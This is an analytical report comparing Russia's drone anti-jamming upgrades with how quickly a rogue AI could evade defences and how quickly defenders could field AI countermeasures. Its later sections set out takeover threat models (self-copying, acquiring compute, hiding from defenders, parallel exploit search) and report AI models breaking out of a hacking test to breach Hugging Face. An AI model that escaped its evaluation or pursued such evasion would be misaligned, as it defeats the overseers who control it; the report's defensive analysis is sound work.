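In 2025, Russia put a new kind of anti-jamming antenna on its main long-range attack drone every few months. Changing the drone itself took much longer. Russia used a jet-powered version in January 2024 but didn't introduce an airframe strong enough for the engine until 2026.

Most of these dates come from the wreckage of downed drones, which Ukrainian specialists examine. They publish photographs of what they find, so Russia's changes are easier to date than Ukraine's. The best record covers the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead hundreds of miles to a fixed target. *From Shahed to Geran*, a September 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, follows the drone from the first wreck, which Ukrainian forces recovered near Kupiansk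 in September 2022.

### How an antenna cancels a jammer

A Geran navigates by satellite. If it loses the signal, it estimates its position from its own movements, and the estimate grows less accurate over time. If the signal returns even briefly, the drone can correct its course, according to Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets*, so Ukraine has to keep jamming it over a long stretch of its route.

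Satellite signals are so weak that a small jammer can drown them out. Russia's main protection is an antenna with several receiving elements. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, so each receives the wave at a different point in its cycle. The electronics shift these copies so that they cancel out when added together, as GPS World's *Anti-jam technology* explains.

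If a jammer's wave reaches the second element of a two-element antenna half a cycle after the first, adding the two copies cancels it. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both elements at once, so its copies reinforce each other. But a wave from a second jammer in another direction might reach the second element a quarter of a cycle late, and much of it would survive.

With n elements, the electronics choose n weights, each of which adjusts the strength and timing of one element's signal. To cancel a jammer, the weighted signals must add up to zero:

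w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + wn × an = 0

Here a1 to an describe the jammer's signal at each element, and w1 to wn are the weights. Each jammer in a new direction adds another equation. The electronics can still find weights that aren't all zero with n − 1 jammers, but with n jammers the only solution is usually to set every weight to zero, which blocks the satellites too. A four-element antenna can therefore cancel three jammers, an eight-element antenna seven and a 16-element antenna 15.

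The real limit can be higher or lower. Park and Seo (2020), in *Single-Antenna-Based GPS Antijamming Method Exploiting Polarization Diversity*, note that filters can remove some extra jammers that transmit on a single frequency. But small errors in matching the elements weaken the cancellation, according to *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026). Each cancelled direction also blocks part of the sky, where the drone may lose a satellite.

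Adding antenna elements forces Ukraine to use more jammers. When Russia put 12-channel antennas on its glide bombs, a specialist nicknamed Alchemist told Trench Art that suppressing them would take "12-fold emitter coverage", because 12 elements can cancel 11 jammers. Russia has to buy one larger antenna per weapon, while Ukraine needs the extra jammers everywhere it wants to protect. A Chinese supplier has since shown a 32-element model, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*.

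Ukraine can also transmit imitation satellite signals, a technique called spoofing. Elmiger, Marti and Studer (2025) point out in *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* that common ways of cancelling jammers fail against these signals. Their method checks whether each signal comes from the direction where its satellite should be. It worked in simulations, but a drone would need new software and more antenna elements to use it.

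### The antennas by date

| First reported on the Geran | Antenna | Elements | Months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 | |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 | About 9 |
| January 2025 | Chinese, in a circle | 8 | About 18 |
| March 2025 | Chinese, in two rings | 16 | 2 |
| About June 2025 | Chinese, in a four-by-four grid | 16 | 3 |
| End of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16, in three rows | 16 | About 6 |

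The five intervals average between seven and eight months. CSIS describes the Geran's cycle as "measured in weeks rather than years", which overstates how quickly the antennas changed, though it fits 2025 better than the years before. Two more Russian antenna models, with eight and 12 elements, appeared on Gerans around mid-2025. Including them, Russia introduced five new types in the 11 months after January, or about one every nine weeks.

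That pace came partly from having two suppliers. One of the two Geran factories relied heavily on Russian antennas, and the other imported Chinese ones after its Iranian stock ran out. If the second factory used no other antenna design in between, 28 months passed between its first design and its second.

The study's best evidence that changes take weeks is a drone that Ukraine shot down on October 15, 2025. Workers had installed its satellite receiver on October 8, so it went from the factory to its last flight in a week at most. That is fast delivery, but the week doesn't include the time engineers spent finding out they needed the receiver or designing it.

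The first-seen dates are also uncertain. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025) also dates the discovery of the Chinese 16-element antenna to March 2025, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Equips Glide Bombs With 12-Channel Kometa Antennas to Counter Ukrainian Jamming* (2025) dates it to January. A new antenna may fly for weeks before Ukraine recovers one in good condition.

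Finding a new part in one wreck does not show that most drones had it. In the spring of 2025, customers waited three to five months for antennas from the Kometa plant, according to *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026). A year later, Russia had enough antennas to put a 12-element one on a Gerbera, a foam drone it typically uses as a decoy.

### What the interception rate shows

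Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. A Ukrainian analyst shared on Telegram what appears to be a Russian technical report that attributes this to the design of the Kometa-R8. This eight-element antenna apparently consisted of two four-element modules side by side, and the report recommended arranging eight elements in a circle instead. If the two modules worked separately, each could cancel only three jammers, and the R8 would have been little better than the antenna it replaced.

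This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Other Russian weapons carried the R8 by March 2024, but CSIS isn't sure that the Geran ever did. The interception rate also includes drones that Ukraine shot down, which a better antenna wouldn't prevent. More guns, better radar coverage or a change in Russian routes could have raised the rate.

May 2024 was also an unusually good month for Ukraine's air defence. On average, about 14% of the drones had got through up to then, according to *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024). The interception rate has since risen without any reported antenna fault, from just over 85% in February 2026 (Arizona Daily Star) to nearly 92% in May (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 92% of drones amid intensified aerial attacks*).

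If the Russian report was right, the fix took about eight months, from the May peak to the first circular antennas in January 2025. Those antennas were Chinese, so Russia may have bought a better product before it could redesign its own.

The number of drones that disappear or go off course is a more direct measure of jamming. Ukraine recorded 23 of 105 drones (22%) as lost on October 2, 2024, and 50 of 110 (45%) on December 1 and 2, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024). Between March 1 and May 12, 2025, after the new antennas began to appear, the figure was 2,785 of 7,974 (35%), according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025).

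The fall from 45% to 35% is consistent with the antennas helping, but one night in December is weak evidence about a whole winter. In early 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official still claimed that electronic warfare could stop nearly half the Gerans in some attacks. CSIS writes that Russia added antenna elements every time Ukrainian jamming improved, but doesn't say when those improvements happened. The antenna dates therefore show how often Russia changed a part, but we can't use them to calculate Russia's fielding time (D) or workaround time (R).

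### From a taped-on modem to a standard part

In November 2023, Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, along with two antennas and a power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem sent the drone's position over Ukraine's own mobile network. If the messages stopped before the drone reached its target, Russian planners could guess that air defences had shot it down around its last reported position and send the next drones around them.

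Several months later, another drone carried a modem with a video camera. By early 2025 Russia was fitting a standard unit with a Raspberry Pi computer, two Chinese modems and both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards. Nearly all Gerans had one by June, taped to the outside, and by the end of the year it was inside the body. The modem took 19 months to go from the first known test to almost the whole fleet. By August 2025, Ukraine had been trying to catch up on fibre-optic drones for slightly less time than that.

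Russia deployed its next communications system faster. In the summer of 2025 it began fitting Gerans with mesh radios, which pass a signal from drone to drone and let an operator in Russia steer one over Ukraine. Every series of the Geran used them by early 2026. A mesh works well only if many drones carry the radio, so Russia had reason to keep small trials short. Pilots now steer about 20% of the drones by hand, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia tried to kill Ukraine’s most public Shahed analyst*.

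Other experiments were not widely adopted or are still in progress. A Geran with a Starlink satellite terminal turned up in September 2024, but Russia never made the terminal standard. In May 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, suspected that some drones carried jammers against interceptor drones and radars, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's official reveals how Russia learned to jam interceptor drones* (2026). An American analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* thought the early results looked mixed.

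### Why the jet engine needed a new airframe

Until 2026, Russian engineers made nearly all their changes within the original Iranian airframe. They could replace the antenna without changing the warhead, and work on both at once, but they couldn't change the drone's speed without changing other parts.

An Iranian jet-powered model, the Shahed-238, appeared in Ukraine in January 2024. Russia used at least eight jet drones on the night of July 30, 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Jet Drone Mimics Cruise Missile*. Russia's version of the Shahed-238, the Geran-3, could reach about 300 miles an hour, twice the top speed of the propeller model. But the old airframe wasn't strong enough for the forces at that speed.

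The Geran-4, introduced in 2026, has a reinforced and more aerodynamic body. Its top speed is only about 10 miles an hour higher, but it can manoeuvre at around 190 to 250 miles an hour. The Geran-5 replaces the triangular wing with a shape closer to a cruise missile's. By August 2026, Russia was building about 3,000 of the two models combined each month and had stopped making the Geran-3, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026). That was 31 months after the first jet model appeared.

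Russia began developing jet drones before interceptors gave it its main reason to finish them. Interceptor drones were bringing down roughly half of incoming Shahed-type drones by June 2026, up from about 10% over the winter, Beskrestnov said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief gave a figure of 70% for February, but it covered only the Kyiv region. Beskrestnov thought the ordinary, non-jet model would stop making sense for Russia once interception passed 70 to 80%. Russia could increase jet drone production within months because it had already spent two years on the design.

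Russia also cut its output of attack drones while it reorganised its factories for the new airframe. A new antenna wouldn't have required that disruption. Russia is probably building new launch sites in the west of the country partly so that the faster models can reach western Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 17, 2026* (2026). In August 2026, jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks, but propeller models were still more common overall, according to a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman cited in Rozouvan's *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (2026).

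### How Russia spreads what works

Russia builds the Geran at two sites. The factory in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan started by assembling Iranian parts under a $1.75 billion deal. The Kupol plant in Izhevsk, owned by the state company Almaz-Antey, began its own version in 2023.

Alabuga tends to improvise, while Izhevsk usually builds to a higher standard. The taped-on modem may have come from students at Alabuga's technical college. When Russia began painting the drones black for night attacks, Izhevsk painted the whole drone, while Alabuga at first painted only the underside. But Izhevsk sometimes improvises too. To get a heavier warhead, it put two existing warheads back to back, while Alabuga developed a single charge of nearly 200 pounds.

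CSIS couldn't tell whether the two factories mainly compete or cooperate. Either way, Russia can try two solutions to the same problem, and a shortage at one supplier won't necessarily stop both factories. Like Ukraine, Russia also accepts that many of the drones it launches will be experimental.

Once a change works, Russia can apply it at both sites, as it did with the mesh radios. It also more than doubled its monthly drone launches, from 2,599 in January 2025 to 5,438 in June, according to Respublica's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* (2025). About 12.5% hit their targets that spring, close to the earlier average of 14%. At 12.5%, January's launches would produce about 325 hits and June's about 680. Russia may have gained more that year from building more drones than from improving their antennas.

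At the front, specialist drone units such as Rubicon, which the Russian defence ministry set up in 2024, test equipment and tactics and train other crews. In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War found that Russia's new combinations of drone tactics and equipment were helping its troops advance.

How quickly Russia copies Ukrainian ideas is less clear. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) calls Russia a "fast follower" and reports that it needed a month or more to counter an innovation in early 2023 but as little as two or three days by 2024–2025. The same article puts Russia's usual lag at three to six months. These estimates may cover different kinds of change, since two days might be enough to change a jammer's frequency but is hardly enough to supply an army with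 new jammers.

### Western guided weapons

Russian jamming also greatly reduced the accuracy of several guided weapons that the United States gave Ukraine. The Excalibur shell is the best-known case. Patt's figures for its six-week fall from 70% to 6% came from the military analyst Jack Watling. Ukrainian data on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 suggest a slower decline. Confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*.

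Both accounts could be right if most of the fall happened within six weeks. The last figures are less reliable than the first, because crews fired far fewer shells by then and often couldn't see where the shells landed, according to the Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

| Weapon | What happened | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Hit rate fell to about 6% by August 2023 | None by May 2024; US deliveries had stopped about six months earlier |
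| JDAM, an aircraft bomb | Missed by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile within weeks of its introduction in February 2023 | About 3 months |
| GLSDB, a ground-launched glide bomb | Ukraine withdrew it soon after its introduction in early 2024 | About a year |

The JDAM shows that the United States and its manufacturers can respond quickly. They delivered guidance systems more resistant to jamming in May 2023, but Russia stepped up its jamming and the hit rate reached a low in July. If the fix took three months to arrive and worked for two, the bombs were protected for 40% of those five months. That figure understates their performance, because they still hit more than 60% of the time for much of the year.

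The GLSDB took longer partly because jamming wasn't its only problem. It combines a small aircraft bomb with a rocket motor, and when Ukrainian aircraft dropped the same type of bomb, nearly 90% hit their targets. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, said a weapon that experts identified as the GLSDB had failed for several reasons, including logistics. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported that the upgrade strengthened connections inside the weapon and was followed by 19 test firings. Once the weapon was ready, Ukraine could expect it within days because the United States already had a stockpile in Europe.

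A senior US defence official told the Post that fixes sometimes took only hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained of bureaucracy and said they had received no answer about Excalibur.

Ukraine also found ways to work around jamming without a technical fix. Jamming could push guided HIMARS rockets 50 feet or more off target, so Ukraine sometimes used drones to destroy the jammers before firing. It also asked for older unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area and don't need a satellite signal. British Storm Shadow missiles resist jamming better because they also navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

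Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in May 2024 to become ineffective within a year. If a weapon stays effective for a year, a fix as quick as the JDAM's would keep it working 80% of the time, while one as slow as the GLSDB's would keep it working only half the time.

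## How fast a rogue AI could change its methods

Russia took months to put new antennas on its drones and more than two years to build an airframe strong enough for a jet engine. A rogue AI that attacked computer networks wouldn't need a factory for most of its changes, so it might get around some defences in hours. If it fought with drones, it would need parts and production lines, so its workaround time (R) would be much closer to Russia's.

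Nobody has measured R for a rogue AI, because no AI system is known to have fought a sustained campaign against defenders. The evidence consists of real attacks by people using AI, experiments on simulated networks, and scenarios about systems more capable than today's.

### What a rogue AI would have, and lack

Nobody could call off a rogue AI, and it could work without rest and run many copies of itself at once. But it would start without territory, factories or a budget, and would have to find computers to run on and a way to pay for them.

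The closest real event so far took place in July 2026. OpenAI said on July 21 that its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The breach shows that an AI can leave its developer's control and break into another company's systems. It doesn't give a value for R, because it was a single intrusion and not a long contest in which defenders blocked one method after another.

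### The four parts of workaround time

Once a countermeasure is in use, an adversary has to do four things to get around it:

R = noticing + devising + testing + spreading

A rogue AI can notice immediately that a method has failed if it gets an error message, as software often does. Noticing takes longer if defenders quietly watch an intruder instead of blocking it. It is harder to learn from drones that disappear over enemy territory, which may be why Russia put modems on its Geran drones.

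Devising another method is mostly reasoning, which an AI does at computer speed. The AI still needs computing hardware, and more if many copies work on the problem.

Testing is quick if the AI can practise on its own copy of the software it wants to defeat. If it can only test on the real target, every failed attempt may alert the defenders. A new drone antenna has to be tested in flight, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the flight.

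A rogue AI could spread a new method to its other copies simply by sending them a file. It would take longer if the copies needed retraining, which requires far more hardware, or if defenders had cut some of them off. Spreading a new method across a drone fleet means making and fitting thousands of parts.

An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of how long devising and testing take together. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

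In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than just working through a list of known tricks.

These times aren't measurements of R, because the defences never changed. Nobody was watching the network or responding, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network was small, the goal was narrow, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real security team might have caught the models in the first hour. But AISI thought that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

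A rogue AI could find a new method faster by running many copies of itself. Suppose each attempt takes 15 hours and has a 2% chance of working. One copy would need 50 attempts on average, or about 31 days. If 100 copies each try something different, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds in the first 15 hours, and the average time falls to about 17 hours. At $168 an attempt, the average cost rises from $8,400 to about $19,000, so saving a month costs about $11,000.

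The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of the same model may overlook the same things, in which case the hundredth adds very little. A hundred copies would also make a hundred times as many mistakes for defenders to notice.

### A cyber operation and a drone campaign

An AI that thinks faster shortens only the part of R spent thinking. Suppose people need 14 days to devise and test a workaround, and an AI needs one. New software takes another day to spread, while new drone parts take 45 days, the average wait for made-to-order products in Ukraine's marketplace. The defenders' fielding time (D) is 30 days in both cases.

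| Illustrative campaign | R with people | R with an AI | Defenders' protected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | 15 days | 2 days | Falls from 33% to 6% |
| Drone campaign | 59 days | 46 days | Falls from 66% to 61% |

The AI has the same advantage in both campaigns, but it hardly matters in the drone campaign, because even an AI that could design a new part instantly would have to wait 45 days for delivery.

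The gap would be smaller for changes that need no new parts. For example, an AI could try new radio frequencies faster than a human crew. It could also design several variants in advance and keep them in stock, as Ukraine does with radios.

But an adversary with no country behind it would probably need longer than 45 days. Even companies with Pentagon orders have waited up to six months for motors. A rogue AI would have to buy its parts through people or companies that either were willing to deal with it or had been deceived about who the customer was. Those people would work at human speed, and any of them might go to the police.

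### People attacking with AI agents

Attacks in 2026 show how AI changes hacking when people direct it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

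The NCSC found that these tools were faster than human attackers, cheap to run on a large scale and thorough in their searches. They also learned from their failures instantly, which suggests that noticing a failed method takes almost no time. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be built for stealth.

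A tool can move quickly from one known weakness to the next without inventing a new method. An organisation that has fixed its known weaknesses could hold off such a tool for a long time, however fast it works. Other organisations already have a countermeasure available, but D may still be long because of delays in applying it.

Data breach reports in Japan suggest how large the increase may be. The country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reported 303 in September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in October, from ten to 52. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

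It's much harder to say how much of this increase AI caused. Nippon.com writes only that attackers are thought to have used AI in many of the breaches. One attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. Companies have to report a breach within days of discovering it, so some of October's reports may concern older intrusions. The number of breaches, like the number of deaths from roadside bombs in Iraq, doesn't show how often the attackers changed their methods.

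On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists the rapid modification of failed requests as a common sign of an AI attacker. In the title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not AI far more capable than people. The FBI uses the term because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

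The FBI didn't name any victims or count the attacks. Skinner reported that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and in critical infrastructure.

One of the tools also shows how hard it is to withdraw software once people have copied it. Its developers released it in July for security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, which hosted its code, on October 8. Researchers later counted 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after the takedown, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Some belonged to security researchers, but the takedown clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading. A rogue AI that had already copied itself widely could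 present the same problem.

### Why these attacks are an imperfect guide

The Hacker News reported that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. They also decide when an attack is worth continuing, which may take them a day. A rogue AI would not have that delay. Its goals might also differ. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals. That is reasonable for criminals and spies who adopt a new tool, but a rogue AI would be a new actor with its own goals.

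The attackers also tend to use cheap models, while a rogue AI might be as capable as the best model in any laboratory. These differences probably make R look longer in the attacks of 2026 than it would be for a rogue AI.

In other respects, the comparison with human criminals may make the time a rogue AI would need to change its methods look too short. Human criminals already have bank accounts, accomplices and sometimes a government that leaves them alone. They can risk being noticed, because if defenders shut down one server, they rent another. A rogue AI might lose a great deal by being discovered, since its developer and several governments would presumably start looking for it. To stay hidden, it would have to make fewer attempts and wait longer between them, which would slow it down somewhat.

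Some attacks have had less human involvement. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a spying campaign, reported by the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2025, that AI carried out almost entirely. It also mentions reported attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy urging the United States to speed up AI-based attack and defence, so it has an interest in making the threat sound urgent. In both cases, people had started the campaign for their own purposes.

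### How much warning open-weight models give

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once an open-weight model can carry out a certain kind of attack, criminals can use it and no company can cut them off. The most capable models are usually closed, so users can access them only through the developer.

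In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap may be narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the gap in general abilities was only 93 days on December 3.

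Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to forecast what criminals will soon be able to do. AISI announced on December 1, 2026 that closed models could defeat Zero Energy. If open-weight models follow six to seven months later, people could be running equally capable ones by June or July 2027. The date could be earlier, because the lag starts when the first closed model gains the ability, which may be before anyone tests it.

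Defenders who can field a countermeasure within six months could therefore have it in place before the misuse begins. A fix that took three months, as the one for the JDAM bomb did, would be fast enough. A countermeasure that had to wait 26 months for money from Congress would arrive more than a year and a half late.

Six months can also be less useful than it sounds. In another experiment, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases at about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so the last few days of D, when the fix is public but users don't have it, may be the most dangerous.

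None of this gives any warning of a rogue AI at the frontier. The forecast works because the public sees a closed model do something months before criminals can. A rogue frontier model would itself be the closed model, so the first sign of a new ability might be its use against somebody. The developer's own tests could provide some warning, but only if they revealed what the model could do before it had a chance to escape, and the breach at Hugging Face happened during a test.

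### Whether institutions could keep up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known proponents of the view that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the contest to a chess match against a far stronger program, in which a player can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves. They also think an AI wouldn't need a body, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

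This scenario is hypothetical and depends on the AI being far more capable than any human organisation. Zero Energy offers some evidence that AI abilities can rise quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models could defeat a well-defended network.

Chess players start with the same pieces, but a rogue AI would start with almost none, an important difference that the chess comparison leaves out. A grandmaster who has only a king and a pawn can lose to a competent amateur. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a clever enough AI would acquire more resources before anyone noticed. That may be true of money and stolen computer access, but it is less convincing for drones or power stations, which take time to build however clever the builder is.

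Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to change the economy because companies, professions and governments adopt new methods slowly. They also argue that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power over the world, and they expect AI to help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

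By November 2026, major technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Reports that autumn described incident responders as strained by a wave of newly disclosed flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this "seems like the system working".

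David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The Firefox experiment suggests the same, since finding a flaw before attackers do helps defenders little if they are too slow to deliver the fix.

Slow adoption by institutions also doesn't imply that an adversary will be slow. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system, but an attacker doesn't ask for approval, and people were misusing the security-testing tool within weeks of its release. The organisational limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would mostly slow the defenders, which could lengthen D while leaving R unchanged.

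Physical limits are a stronger argument, and the need for computing hardware would constrain even a purely digital campaign. At the Zero Energy price, a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour to run. A thousand copies running continuously would cost about $260,000 a day, so a rogue AI could afford a small team of copies much more easily than a large one. It would also need somewhere to run them. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the US government has considerable influence over where a large number of copies could run. But the same newsletter reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months, so a theft of computing power that would be conspicuous today may be easier to overlook in a few years.

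Much of the disagreement is about what the AI would need after it had broken in. It could steal money, copy itself and disrupt networks at computer speed. Replacing the people who run power stations and chip factories would take much longer, and until then the AI would depend on the society it was attacking. Defenders could use that time only if they had noticed the attack and could still communicate to organise a response.

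## How fast defenders could field AI countermeasures

The Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, but the best-documented upgrade of 2026 took about eight weeks. Even 30 days would be far too slow against an AI that could get around a defence in a day. Defenders would have to do most of the work before an attack and make their systems harder to take over.

An AI countermeasure could monitor a network for intruders, find and repair flaws in software, or trace which machines an attacker has reached and isolate those machines. It could also help analysts study a captured copy of a hostile model to learn what it can do. Defenders have to complete six stages, some of which can overlap, before any of these tools protects anyone.

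| Stage | What defenders have to do | Closest military evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pay for the software and the computers that run it | Up to 26 months or more for an ordinary new idea |
| Access | Get the use of a capable model | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform |
| Adaptation | Connect the model to the network's records and tools | Ukrainian units that rewrite their own drone software |
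| Testing | Check that the tool catches intruders and doesn't disrupt normal work | Security approval, often three to six months |
| Authority to act | Get permission to change or disconnect a system | Very little |
| Deployment | Install the tool on enough networks and train people to use it | Software releases, sometimes only once a year |

The military evidence is strongest on funding and security approval. It is weakest on authority to act, because a defender usually needs the owner's permission to disconnect a private data centre or a hospital, while a Ukrainian crew can jam a Russian drone without such permission. The Pentagon's "authority to operate" isn't evidence on this point, since it only allows software to run on a military network.

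### The 30-day aim and the actual dates

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the 30-day goal in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models "months or years old", and he made quick delivery a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by law. Some of the money came from the July 2025 reconciliation law.

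The best place to check progress is GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini on December 9, 2025, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users by the end of August.

| Model or service | Start of the wait | Arrival on GenAI.mil | Wait |
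|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial customers get access, February 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI announces the plan, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | General release, July 9, 2026 | Still to come on August 31 | More than 53 days |
| Grok | Officials say it will follow soon, December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
| Claude | Officials say it will follow soon, December 2025 | Not added because of a dispute | None |

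Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, was pleased that Pentagon users were "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). She said Google could get its software approved faster because it serves the government from its commercial cloud instead of building separate data centres. Dahut was promoting her own product, but her explanation makes sense, since reviewers don't have to examine a second set of data centres.

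ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that the service was coming. As of mid-June, it was due in "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel (2026) in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Even then, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra promised "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The service had thus missed the 30-day aim by the day it launched.

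The eight weeks are the fairer test of the 30-day aim, because moving from one version of Gemini to the next is more like changing a drone's radio. Adding a supplier is more like buying a new type of drone, so a defender may wait closer to 203 days if the best model for a job comes from a new supplier. Open-weight models have taken about that long to catch up with the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so criminals could by then be running an equally capable model.

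### Approval, adaptation and the remaining stages

Much of the wait is for security approval. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied. He adds that the services don't formally recognize each other's tests. If the Air Force approves an AI that predicts engine failures, the Navy still has to test it from the beginning before using it on a ship's turbines. The Navy may also have to relabel its own data first, because the services describe their data differently. The Army often needs a further assessment before it can move a tool from an office network to equipment in the field.

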